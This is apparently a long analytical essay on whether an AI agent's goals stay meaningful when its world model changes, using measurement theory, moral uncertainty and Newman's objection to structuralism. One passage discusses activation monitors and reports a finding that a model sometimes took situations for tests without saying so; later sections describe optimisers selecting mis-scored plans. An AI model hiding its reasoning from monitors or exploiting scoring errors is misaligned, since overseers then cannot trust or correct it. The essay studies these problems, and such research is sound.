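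Models apply a written definition much more consistently when it is more detailed. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, compared one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents that explain how to label boundary cases. The harassment document has more than 300 lines. Six models applied both versions to 1,200 real conversations per category. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the paragraph, and in 0.4 with the long document. These rates are for typical traffic, which is nearly all harmless, so high agreement is easy to reach. The smaller GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed with Opus in up to 6.8 of every 1,000 conversations, usually because it reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions.

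Even with the long documents, three of the strongest models still disagreed 191 times. In most of the cases that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, the models had cited different provisions of the same document, so a new provision can settle one case and create a conflict in another. Berlin and Swanda also found the gaps in their documents by looking for disagreements between current models. They tested the result on fresh conversations, but a later model might misread passages that no current model misreads.

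### Rewording a rule and adding others

Two sentences can state the same requirement in different words, and a verdict that changes between them depends partly on the wording. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 rules for support conversations in several equivalent forms, in Korean and English. Six inexpensive models changed their verdict between forms in 11% to 15% of cases. One model correctly noted that a counsellor had summarised the conversation at the end, then judged that the counsellor had broken a rule against finishing without a summary. Models from different companies also agreed with each other less when the rules were in Korean than when they were in English (a kappa of 0.69 against 0.75).

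Claude drafted all the rules, and no human checked them before the experiment, so some of the pairs may differ in meaning. The larger Claude Opus 5.5, which also did more reasoning, was much more consistent. On the constructed Korean test cases, it changed its verdict between plain and negated forms 3.5% of the time with Korean rules and never with English ones. Better models may remove much of this problem. But two models from the same company agreed barely more often than two from different companies, so a developer can't assume that a new model will apply a rule the same way its predecessor did.

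Whether a model finds that a rule was broken can also depend on the other rules in the document. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, simplified OpenAI's Model Spec to 57 rules and had six models apply them to 500 conversations, first one rule at a time and then all together. Depending on the model, verdicts differed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and the models were nearly always more lenient when they saw the full list. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent to try giving melatonin to a ten-year-old for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violations when it saw all 57. With the full list, all six models were also more lenient about a rule that forbids an AI to pursue objectives nobody gave it.

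Leniency isn't always a mistake, since lawyers also read a provision in light of the whole statute. But it means that a developer can weaken a goal by adding other rules, without changing the goal's text. Liao and colleagues substantially reduced the inconsistency by training a model to match its own separate verdicts. Making models go through the rules one by one was less reliable and increased the inconsistency for two of the six models.

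A written goal therefore passes the test when its text clearly settles the case. Otherwise, the result depends on how each model interprets the text. A written goal is still better than a probe because people can read it, compare a model's judgment with what they meant, and add a ruling for the next model. However, the studies all used models as judges. An agent pursuing a written goal may search for options that the wording doesn't clearly cover, where models agree least.

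### Monitors stated in words

Words can also describe what happens inside a network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks fully to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss problems. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

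A monitor that reads activations could apply a written rule, such as "raise an alarm if the description mentions hiding an action from the user", if a tool translated the activations into text. The rule would not need converting when the network's coordinates change, but the translator depends on those coordinates. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such a translator. A verbaliser $v$ turns an activation $h$ into text, and a reconstructor $r$ turns the text back into an activation. Both are trained to make $r(v(h))$ close to $h$. If an engineer rotates the network's coordinates, the rotation must be undone before activations reach the verbaliser, or the verbaliser must be retrained. Retraining needs only activations from the network, whereas refitting a probe takes labelled examples of the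 property it detects.

The training objective doesn't determine what the words mean. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "open" wherever it now writes "closed", and the other way round, and the reconstructor read the two words in the same swapped sense. If $\sigma$ is the swap, then

$$r\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(v(h)))\big) = r(v(h))$$

so the reconstruction is exactly as good as before. As in the ring of identical rooms, something else has to break the symmetry. Here it is probably the starting point, since both parts begin as copies of a language model that already uses the words in the ordinary way. Training doesn't explicitly reward them for continuing to do so. When descriptions from Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that the model sometimes took a situation for a test without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had good reason to check the finding with independent methods, as they did.

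## Can an agent unsure between models add up utilities across them?

A learning agent rarely drops one model and adopts another outright. More often several models fit its observations, and it gives each some probability. If each model $m$ comes with its own translated utility function $U_m$, the obvious way to score an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_m P(m)\,U_m(a)$$

where $U_m(a)$ is the action's expected utility on model $m$. This adds numbers from different utility functions, so it makes sense only if a unit of utility is worth the same on every model.

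Suppose a household robot has the goal of keeping as many rooms warm as possible, and it can heat either the attic or the cellar. It has two models of the house, which make different predictions about how heat spreads, and it gives each a probability of one half. The wall model divides the house into spaces enclosed by walls, with four in the attic and one in the cellar. The air model divides it into bodies of air that exchange little heat, with one in the attic and four in the cellar. If each model's spaces are counted as rooms, heating the attic is worth four times as much as heating the cellar under the wall model, and a quarter as much under the air model.

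### Two averages that contradict each other

If heating the cellar is assigned a value of 1 in both models, heating the attic has an average value of $(4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125$, so the robot should heat the attic. If heating the attic is assigned a value of 1 instead, heating the cellar averages 2.125, so the robot should heat the cellar, even though its beliefs and values are the same as before.

The choice of unit matters because it rescales the two models by different amounts. Measuring in cellars divides the air model's room counts by four and leaves the wall model's unchanged. The air model favours the cellar, so the cellar loses. Whichever option is the unit, the models that value it most lose influence.

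Each model's utilities are determined only up to a positive affine transformation. If nothing links the models, we can multiply the wall model's utilities by $a_1$ and the air model's by $a_2$, much as we could rescale the two judges' ratings separately. The attic's advantage over the cellar is then

$$P_1 a_1\,[U_1(\text{attic}) - U_1(\text{cellar})] + P_2 a_2\,[U_2(\text{attic}) - U_2(\text{cellar})]$$

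Any added constants cancel, as long as the robot's choice is not evidence about which model is right. But the two brackets have opposite signs, so the result can depend on the ratio of $a_1$ to $a_2$. The claim "Heating the attic has the higher expected utility" is therefore meaningless here, though it would be meaningful if both models favoured the attic.

The calculation has the same form as the two-envelopes paradox. You hold one of two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other, but you don't know which. If yours contains $x$, the other contains $2x$ or $x/2$, which seems to average $1.25x$, so you should swap. By the same argument, you should then swap back. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, traces one version of the argument to a unit that varies. If the envelopes hold \$50 and \$100, then $x$ is \$50 when the other envelope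 holds more and \$100 when it holds less. Ackermans proves that a varying unit is safe to use if the amounts measured in it are constant within each case and the unit itself has the same expected value in each case. The total in both envelopes meets this condition, but the amount in yours does not. We can check the condition for money because dollars give us a common unit across the cases, but we would first need to find such a unit for two models.

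Charities face this problem when they compare helping people with helping animals. Tomasik's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty* considers a choice between helping two elephants and one human. Helping the elephants is worth twice as much if all animals count equally, but half as much if they count by brain size. For someone who believes both views equally, either choice can have 1.25 times the expected value of the other, depending on which one is used as the unit of value.

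### Fixing the unit in the old model

Both of the robot's utility functions are translations of one older goal, which the envelope puzzle lacks. De Blanc's formula gives each new state an average of old utilities, so multiplying the old utilities by ten also multiplies the translated ones by ten under both models. This means $a_1$ and $a_2$ are always equal, so the sum is meaningful.

The answer still depends on what the translation holds fixed. In the old model, the kitchen and the hall were each one room. In both new models, the wall model and the air model, the kitchen is one space, but in the air model the hall contains two bodies of air. The table shows the value of heating each place under the wall model, under the air model, and on average.

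| Unit | Attic (wall, air, average) | Cellar (wall, air, average) |
|---|---|---|
| The cellar | 4, 0.25, 2.125 | 1, 1, 1 |
| The attic | 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 4, 2.125 |
| The kitchen | 4, 1, 2.5 | 1, 4, 2.5 |
| The hall | 4, 0.5, 2.25 | 1, 2, 1.5 |

Using the kitchen gives a tie, and using the hall favours the attic. Both were ordinary rooms in the old model, so the old goal doesn't determine which one to use.

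*Solution to the Two Envelopes Problem for Moral Weights* (St. Jules, 2024) defends this kind of remedy for animals. On this view, people value their own experiences directly, whichever theory of consciousness is correct, just as water didn't become less important when chemists found that it was H₂O. Human welfare should therefore be the fixed unit. If a chicken's welfare is equally likely to count for 1% of a human's or for nothing, it counts for 0.5% on average. Fixing the chicken's value instead would make a human worth either 100 chickens or infinitely many, so the average would be infinite.

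However, St. Jules accepts that the problem returns if there are several human reference points. A particular pain might matter twice as much as a particular frustrated wish, or half as much. If both are equally likely, the pain and the wish each matter 1.25 times as much as the other on average, depending on which one is used as the unit. St. Jules proposes doing the calculation separately for each reference point and combining the results with a method that doesn't compare units.

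MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) find a similar inconsistency between moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty*. Utilitarians count every extra year of life equally, while prioritarians give more weight to people who have had less. Suppose the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. Saving a 16-year-old who will then live to 25 is worth 9 to the utilitarian and $\sqrt{25} - \sqrt{16} = 1$ to the prioritarian. If we use this rescue to set the exchange rate, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If we use the rescue of a 64-year-old who will then live to 73, one prioritarian unit equals about 17.

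They nevertheless reject the general claim that such comparisons are always meaningless. That claim would follow if a moral theory were only a ranking of prospects, but they argue that a theory also includes reasons for its ranking. Someone who used to favour family over strangers might come to value everyone equally, either by caring more about strangers or by caring less about family. The two resulting views rank all options identically, but more is at stake on the first. For an artificial agent, the history of its utility functions could provide the same basis for comparison, but only if the designer keeps a record of it.

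### Giving every model an equal say

Another approach ignores what the utilities refer to and uses only their spread. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed scoring the worst available option as 0 and the best as 1 on every theory. If the robot can heat the attic, heat the cellar or do nothing, the wall model's scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, and the air model's are 0.25, 1 and 0, so heating the attic ties with heating the cellar.

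We can add an option that the robot would never choose, such as opening a skylight. This makes no difference on the wall model but cools four bodies of air on the air model, so the air model's utilities now run from −4 to 4 instead of from 0 to 4. On the air model, the attic's score becomes 0.625, while the cellar's stays at 1. Averaged across the two models, the attic wins by 0.81 to 0.63.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the theories' variances, where a variance is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. A theory that gives every option the same value has no influence on a decision, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that, so equal variances give every theory equal influence. The skylight still breaks the robot's tie under this rule, and so does listing an option twice. If the robot can heat the cellar through either of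 two vents and counts them separately, the standard deviation falls from 1.70 to 1.50 on the wall model and rises from 1.70 to 1.79 on the air model, and the attic wins. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, which is divided among its parts when the option is split. This works, but the agent then has to carry the sizes over whenever its ontology changes, like the reference density in a repaired entropy objective.

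Giving each theory equal say also ignores real differences in what is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian theory that counts only humans with one that also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. Before normalisation, a world of 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second, and the humans account for 100 on both. Normalising by range reduces the 500 to 100 and the humans' share of it to 20. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend normalising by variance only for theories that really can't be compared.

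Some people favor giving every theory equal say because it stops a theory with enormous stakes from dominating the decision. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody would treat an empirical hypothesis this way. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This hypothesis dominated the calculation, but that was no reason to count the destruction of the planet as less bad. Their reply seems even stronger for an agent's world models, because those are empirical hypotheses.

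Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods that avoid comparing units, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expected value on every theory. For example, suppose an agent gives equal probability to three models and receives three offers. Each offer loses 3 on a different model and gains 1 on the other two. If the agent normalises each decision separately, the three models get equal weight each time, so the two gains outweigh the one loss and the agent accepts every offer. It ends up with $1 + 1 - 3 = -1$ on all three models. Setting each model's scale once, for all the offers together, would avoid this. But MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalise each decision separately, partly because nobody can survey every conceivable option.

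### Multiplying, or not combining at all

The geometric mean removes the unit, as it did for the two judges. Here $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25} = 1$, so the attic and the cellar tie. But this measures utility from the result of doing nothing, and utilities have no real zero. If we measure instead from a standby setting worth 0.5 on the wall model and 0 on the air model, the attic wins, because $3.5 \times 1$ is more than $0.5 \times 4$. Options worse than the zero point, such as the skylight, have no sensible score. An option worth zero on one model scores zero overall, even if that model has a probability of 1% and the option is excellent on all the others.

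The robot could also act only on comparisons that hold on both models. On both, heating either place is better than doing nothing, but the robot would have no basis for choosing which place to heat. Or it could follow whichever model is most probable. This always gives an answer unless two models tie, but a change in probability from 49% to 51% can then reverse every decision, however much is at stake on the other model. Gustafsson's argument was originally directed against this rule.

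The philosopher Jacob Ross suggests using judgments about which choice is right to compare the stakes across theories. If a person has 10% belief in one theory and 90% in another, and it is right for them to do what the less likely theory recommends, then the difference at stake on that theory must be at least nine times as large as on the other. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the reasoning, since we judge such a choice to be right because we already know the stakes. The objection is weaker for an artificial agent whose utilities only summarize its preferences. Those utilities came from choices between gambles, so they could equally come from choices that span several models.

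### Preferences over propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory in the 1960s that needs only one ordering. It ranks propositions, such as "the attic is warm" or "the attic is warm and the air model is right". Every proposition $X$ has a probability $P(X)$ and a utility $U(X)$, which describes how good it would be to learn that $X$ is true. If $X$ and $Y$ can't both be true, then

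$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

In Bolker-Jeffrey theory, a proposition doesn't have to describe the world completely. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a refreshing swim with friends. Its value depends on whether the swimmer gets cramp, and the value of swimming with cramp depends on whether they drown. The theory assumes that every proposition can be divided further like this, so utility depends on probability at every level of detail.

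*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) uses this theory to argue against "reductive utility", Demski's term for the view that a utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. On that view, the function needs a way to detect anything that isn't basic physics, and its inputs change whenever the agent's theory of physics changes. If utilities attach to propositions instead, propositions about tables can have utilities as directly as propositions about quarks. The robot can value "the attic is warm" before it has any view about walls or bodies of air, and the value of that proposition is automatically an average over the models.

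Demski also objects to the requirement that a program can compute utility from a description of the world. Suppose pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can recognise a history in which nobody ever presses the button, because it would have to check infinitely many days. An agent can still estimate the probability of a press and update it daily. A reviewer of the essay replies that no algorithm can compute this probability if the button is pressed exactly when a randomly chosen program halts.

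### What the ordering leaves open

In the usual theory, choices determine probabilities completely, and utilities up to a unit and a zero. Bolker proved that an ordering of propositions determines less. Let the zero of utility be the value of learning nothing new. Then, as Broome shows, the following changes preserve the whole ordering for any $a > 0$ and any $c$ that keeps the new probabilities positive:

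$$P'(X) = P(X)\,[1 + c\,U(X)], \qquad U'(X) = \frac{a\,U(X)}{1 + c\,U(X)}$$

The table applies this with $a = 1$ and $c = 0.5$ to new utilities for the robot, under which the wall model is better news than the air model.

| Proposition | $P$ | $U$ | $P'$ | $U'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attic heated, wall model right | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Cellar heated, wall model right | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Attic heated, air model right | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
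| Cellar heated, air model right | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

Heating the attic beats heating the cellar in both versions, with utilities of 0.5 and −0.5 before the change and 0.4 and −0.67 after it. But the wall model's probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the claim that the two models are equally likely is meaningless if we have only the ordering. Ratios of utility differences, which are meaningful on an interval scale, are meaningless here too, because the step from −1 to 0 is half as large as the step from 0 to 2 before the change and twice as large after it. Heating the attic also becomes evidence for the wall model, whose probability is now 80% if the robot heats the attic and 67% if it heats the cellar. Demski's *Probability Is Real and Value Is Complex* finds the same odd effect in an example with two paths.

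The product of probability and utility stays the same, apart from the unit. In the table it is 0.5, 0, −0.25 and −0.25 in both versions. So the ordering determines how much each possibility contributes to a decision, but not whether a large contribution comes from high probability or high stakes. The robot therefore no longer needs to know how a unit of utility on one model compares with a unit on the other, which was the original difficulty.

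This freedom seems fairly harmless. Two agents with the same ordering but different numbers will still agree after learning any proposition in it, because they then compare only the propositions that include the new evidence. For reward functions that differ by redistribution, such agreement isn't guaranteed. A designer who wants definite probabilities can get them by adding judgments about which propositions are more likely, or by using utilities with no upper or lower limit. Broome explains that other theories get definite probabilities by requiring preferences about arbitrary gambles, such as one that makes tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts it as an advantage of Jeffrey and Bolker's theory that agents needn't rank things they consider impossible.

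### Where the preferences come from

The theory assumes the ordering is given. The robot must rank "the attic is warm and the wall model is right" against "the cellar is warm and the air model is right", and a designer who mentioned only rooms hasn't told it how. The axioms can show that a ranking is inconsistent but don't supply one. The reviewer of Demski's essay similarly objects that the theory only hints at a solution until someone explains in what language the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their values. The axioms also assume that the ordering already covers every proposition, including those of theories nobody has thought of yet.

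*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) relaxes that last assumption. Its agents start with a coarse set of propositions and refine it as they think. The main constraint is a reflection principle, under which an option's current value must equal the value the agent expects to give it after refinement.

Applied to the robot, this principle can even determine how the models' units compare. Suppose that before it had either model, the robot valued heating the attic at 3 and the cellar at 2, with doing nothing at 0. Let $x$ be the value of warming one walled space and $y$ the value of warming one body of air. With equal belief in the two models,

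$$\frac{4x + y}{2} = 3, \qquad \frac{x + 4y}{2} = 2$$

so $x = 4/3$ and $y = 2/3$, and a walled space counts for twice as much as a body of air. If the robot had valued the attic at more than four times the cellar, no positive values would fit. And if it had never compared the two places, it would have no equations to solve.

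## Where does the comparison with measurement fail?

Measurement theorists designed the meaningfulness criterion for changes of scale, such as a shop's switch from pounds to kilograms, which leaves the potatoes and the balance the same. When an agent switches from atoms to quantum fields, its ontology changes, and the things its numbers used to describe may drop out of its model. We therefore need good reasons to apply the criterion to such a change.

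### Does the measured structure stay fixed?

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the structure that measurement theory holds fixed is a model. Wolff (2023) describes how much idealization this takes in *The Philosophical Significance of the Representational Theory of Measurement*. The theory's axioms usually assume perfect comparisons and infinitely many objects. In a real row of rods, each may look as long as the next although the first is visibly longer than the last, so "looks as long as" isn't transitive. Someone has to decide whether this failure comes from the observer's eyesight or from the attribute being measured. Scientists also revise these models. Wolff cites Hasok Chang's account of temperature, in which later improvements led researchers to correct earlier steps.

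So measurement has the same problem, and the criterion doesn't solve it there either, because it applies only after someone has chosen a model.

A better reply is that new theories in physics often keep much of the old structure. In the 1820s, Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects, assuming that light is a vibration in an all-pervading ether. For light that hits ordinary glass head-on, his equations give about 4%. Electromagnetic theory later dropped the ether vibrations but kept the equations. The goal "make this lens reflect as little light as possible" would remain meaningful after that change, while "keep the ether still" would not. Henri Poincaré and later John Worrall concluded that a theory can be right about the world's structure even if it is wrong about what the world consists of, a view called structural realism.

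In their 2011 survey of the debate, Frigg and Votsis report doubts about how typical Fresnel's case is. Old equations often survive only as a limiting case, as Newton's do in relativity, and even then some structure may change. For example, the order of two measurements can affect their results in quantum mechanics but not in classical physics. A goal may therefore keep its meaning only under the conditions in which the old theory worked well, and an agent with new abilities may soon leave those conditions.

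### Changes that cannot be undone

If we convert a weight to kilograms and back, we get the number we started with, but a change of ontology can lose information. For example, the robot that valued a locked door at 1 and an unlocked one at 0 gave both 0.9 when its new model merged them into "closed". If a later update separates them again, each inherits the 0.9. The robot then has its original ontology back but no longer prefers a locked door to an unlocked one.

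Rizza (2025) points out in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* that measurement theory already covers some one-way changes. For example, we could admit all smooth increasing functions that never get steeper. On the positive numbers, this set includes the square root but not squaring, which would undo it. The square root still gives different numbers to different objects, so it loses no information. Merging two states does lose information, because no function can separate them again.

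We can't require a goal to be invariant under changes that have no inverse. But if the old vocabulary can describe a new state, we can evaluate that state by translating it into the old vocabulary, as de Blanc did. The criterion then becomes a weaker condition on the choice of translation map. If two maps fit the evidence equally well, the goal passes only if both rank the agent's options the same way.

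Translating into the old vocabulary also suggests how to handle a series of updates. The robot can keep its original goal and map each new model directly to the original vocabulary. The locked and unlocked doors then get 1 and 0 again, because the robot lost the distinction between them only by translating an earlier translation.

Learning is rarely like a change of unit, because an agent that has learned something can usually draw distinctions or rule out possibilities that it couldn't before. Some changes of theory are like changes of unit, because the old and new theories are equivalent and a goal stated in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Logicians call two theories definitionally equivalent if each can define the other's basic terms, and if translating any sentence into the other theory and back gives a sentence equivalent to the original. For instance, we can base a theory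 of time on "earlier than" or on "no later than". One moment is no later than another if it is earlier or the same, and it is earlier if it is no later and not the same. A looser standard of equivalence also lets a theory construct new kinds of object, such as lines out of pairs of points.

### Who decides what counts as redescription?

Suppose a house has three doors, each open or closed, which gives eight patterns. A yes-or-no goal specifies which patterns count as success, so there are $2^8 = 256$ such goals. How many of them pass depends on which changes we admit:

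| Changes that count as redescription | Goals that pass | What a passing goal can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | anything |
| Renaming the doors | 16 | how many doors are closed |
| Also swapping "open" and "closed" for all doors at once | 4 | whether all the doors are in the same state |
| Any reshuffling of the eight patterns | 2 | nothing |

The test therefore seems to give whatever result we want. Facts about the system arguably limit the choice. A network's architecture sets a minimum group of changes, and if one door leads outside, renaming the doors breaks a relation in the model. But somebody chose which relations to include, or chose the data from which a network learned them.

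Measurement theorists face similar choices. Wolff notes that we can represent laying rods end to end by multiplying numbers instead of adding them. Rods of 1, 2 and 3 metres could get the numbers 10, 100 and 1,000, since $10 \times 100 = 1{,}000$. Changing the unit of length now raises every number to the same power, so "has twice the number" is no longer meaningful, although the rods have not changed.

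Rizza describes a less obvious case. Narens's explanation of why so few types of scale occur assumes that a scale uses all the real numbers. Peter Cameron showed in 1989 that many more types are possible if a scale uses only rational numbers. But we could not determine by observation whether lengths take all real values or only rational ones.

### What survives every reshuffling

Tarski proposed calling a notion "logical" if every one-to-one transformation of the world onto itself leaves it unchanged. No individual thing qualifies, because some transformation swaps it with another. The only logical properties of a collection concern how many members it has, since a transformation can carry any two things to any other two. An agent limited to such notions could aim to increase the number of things in the world, but not the number of doors.

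Even this result depends on how we set up the problem. Tarski asked whether "is a member of" is a logical notion, and answered "As you wish". Membership survives if we construct collections out of individuals, because moving the individuals also moves the collections. It doesn't survive if we put individuals and collections in a single domain, because we may then reshuffle them separately.

The mathematician Max Newman had already raised a related difficulty for Bertrand Russell, who argued in 1927 that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) explains structure with a map of acquaintances, in which dots stand for people and a line joins any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people. But if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain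 structure, we know almost nothing, because any collection of things has every structure its size allows. For example, if the structure links one object to three others, we can take any four objects, choose one, list its pairs with the rest, and call the list a relation. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that knowledge of the world should depend on observation, but on Russell's view only the number of things would be left to observe.

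A purely structural goal is just as empty. Suppose a designer worries that "door" and "closed" will lose their meaning and replaces them with variables. The goal is now that there are properties $X$ and $Y$ such that something has $X$, and everything that has $X$ has $Y$. The robot has already achieved this, because $X$ and $Y$ can both be "is the kettle".

The goal becomes more demanding if the terms for observable things keep their ordinary meaning, but perhaps not demanding enough. Frigg and Votsis give the theorem that if we replace only a theory's other terms with variables, the result is true exactly when the theory has a model that matches the observable facts and contains the right number of unobservable things. If only camera pictures count as observable, a structural goal therefore reduces to a goal about the pictures and the number of unobservable things, which a photograph taped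 over the lens might satisfy.

### Replies to Newman

Some philosophers think the objection misreads structural knowledge. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that suitable relations exist, which amounts to knowing how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of the actual relations but not the identity of the objects, and this knowledge is far from trivial.

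Others restrict which relations count. David Lewis suggested considering only natural properties, which excludes arbitrary lists of objects. Frigg and Votsis report the objection that views about which kinds are natural may change radically over time. An agent's views might therefore change too. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for natural latents may help, because they pick out variables by their role in prediction. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi would instead add claims about laws and physical necessity. A goal could then require that whatever has $X$ would lose $Y$ if somebody pushed it. This excludes many trivial relations, since pushing a thing doesn't remove it from a list. But Frigg and Votsis say it isn't clear how to justify treating necessity as a basic notion of logic.

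Newman's solution was to admit that we directly know one relation, which he called causal proximity. He added that it is then hard to explain why we shouldn't know other things directly too. That is awkward for Russell, who claimed that we know only structure, but a designer never claimed this about the agent. Newman's argument doesn't apply to de Blanc's method, which keeps the agent's actions and sensor readings fixed and so compares two models with respect to definite relations. Genuine symmetries, like that of the ring of identical rooms, are still a problem.

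### Does it matter what the words refer to?

W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam reached broader conclusions about language. Frigg and Votsis retell a thought experiment in which Quine sends a man into a room we have never seen. The man describes its contents, but he can't pass on his perceptions, only their structure. Putnam argued that even a complete set of true sentences doesn't settle what its words refer to. If we reinterpret every word as if the front door and the kettle had swapped places, every sentence keeps its truth value. "The front door" now refers to the kettle, but "closed" applies to the kettle whenever the front door is closed.

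The reinterpretation doesn't change what the agent does. A robot that wants the kettle to be "closed" in the new sense still has to close the front door. The ranking of its options depends on which situations make the goal's sentence true, and the reinterpretation leaves those the same.

A reinterpretation is dangerous if it matches the old meaning now but not in other situations that the agent could bring about. Suppose a robot's goal is "the front door is closed", and "closed" comes to mean "on the list of things that were closed on Monday", which includes the front door. As long as the door stays closed, the sentence is true in both senses. But in the new sense it remains true whatever the robot does, so the robot has no reason to close the door after someone opens it. A goal therefore needs the right truth conditions in all the situations the agent could bring about, not just the present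 one, though this doesn't require a unique referent for every word.

One could try to settle reference by adding a sentence such as "'door' refers to whatever caused these pictures". Putnam answered that this sentence can be reinterpreted too. Lewis and others replied that a causal link can fix reference whether or not anyone describes it. This reply seems right for a robot, since its camera cable connects it to the hall however we interpret the word "cable". But we would still have to decide which of the pictures' many causes is the door.

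### A goal can pass and be wrong

A meaningful goal can be the opposite of what its designer wants, just as a meaningful statement can be false. For example, "keep the front door open" passes every test of meaningfulness that "keep the front door closed" passes. If a utility function $U$ gives the same ranking under a set of changes, so does $-U$, although its ranking is the reverse of $U$'s.

A goal can also fail the test even though it is exactly what someone wants. Parents who ask a robot to look after their child mean one particular child, however similar the others are. If the robot's model can't distinguish the children, the goal is meaningless in that model. The sensible response is to improve the model so that it can tell them apart, perhaps with a name tag, rather than change the goal to "look after a child".

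Defenders of the test can say that it leaves fewer goals to choose from, even if it can't determine which one to choose. In the house with three doors, anyone who regards the doors as interchangeable has to consider only 16 goals instead of 256. That is useful as long as nobody assumes a goal is good because it passes the test.

### Searching for the exceptions

Trained networks are rarely exactly invariant, so a designer might accept a goal if its ranking changes very little. Small errors are fine for weighing potatoes, because shoppers don't usually look for the potatoes that the scale gets wrong. But an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan may, in effect, be looking for plans that are scored wrongly.

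Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans, worth 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999 under its original goal. Under the translated goal, every plan keeps its value except the worthless one, which is assigned 2. The average error is only 0.002, and 99.8% of all pairs of plans keep their order. But an agent that uses the translated goal to choose among all 1,000 plans will pick the worthless one. If it considers only 10 plans at random, the chance of this is 1%, and with 100 plans it is 10%. The translation is therefore fairly safe for a weak planner that considers few plans, but becomes useless as the the planner gets stronger and considers most of them.

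One remedy is to optimise less. If the agent picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest translated values, it gets the worthless plan only 1% of the time, and the average true value is about 0.94, which is close to the best available. But if the bad plan burns the house down, 1% is still far too often. A stricter remedy is to limit the error on every plan. If no value is wrong by more than 0.01, the plan the agent picks is at most 0.02 worse than the best one. This guarantee holds however hard the agent searches, but a designer can seldom check every plan.

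Measurement can have this problem too. A trader who knows that two scales disagree can buy on the one that reads low and sell on the one that reads high. The meaningfulness criterion can't prevent this, because it deals with differences of unit, not errors.

### Disputes among measurement theorists

The criterion is also controversial in its own field. Falmagne and Narens (1983), who helped develop the theory of meaningfulness, called invariance "ill-understood" but important and useful.

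Joel Michell objects that psychologists routinely put numbers on attributes such as ability, even though their standard methods may not show that these attributes are quantities at all. *Measurement Theory*, a textbook chapter, reports the view that a better foundation would be conjoint measurement, which examines how people or animals respond to combinations of factors. For example, if comfort is the sum of a contribution from warmth and one from quiet, a person who finds 21 degrees more comfortable than 18 in a quiet room should also do so in a noisy one. Rizza adds that a finite set of data can pass such checks and still not fit any suitable scale, so researchers must also check whether a whole system of inequalities has a solution.

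The textbook chapter notes that taking this view seriously could slow psychology down considerably, and that other researchers think current statistical models are already useful. Michell (1997) complains that psychology resists such criticism, and mentions a reviewer who worried that a critical paper implied psychologists should stop measuring.

Michell's question is at least as pressing for AI. A network trained to score harm will produce numbers such as 3.2 whether or not harm is a quantity. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a scale based on the relation "is at least as capable as", which would have to be transitive. It also calls for transformations that preserve meaning across AI systems, but it is an outline of a research programme and doesn't yet supply them. So before we ask whether "keep harm below 3" is meaningful, someone has to show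 that the scores preserve some relation between outcomes, even if only their order.

Wolff argues that measurement theory can't justify the claim that an attribute has a certain structure, and that it doesn't explain what makes a number stand for one thing and not another. A pendulum and a weight on a spring have the same structure, but neither represents the other. The theory does explain which conclusions we may draw from numbers once we have assumed a structure. If that is right, the criterion can detect a goal that depends on an arbitrary code, but something else, such as sensors, examples or words, has to determine what the goal is about.

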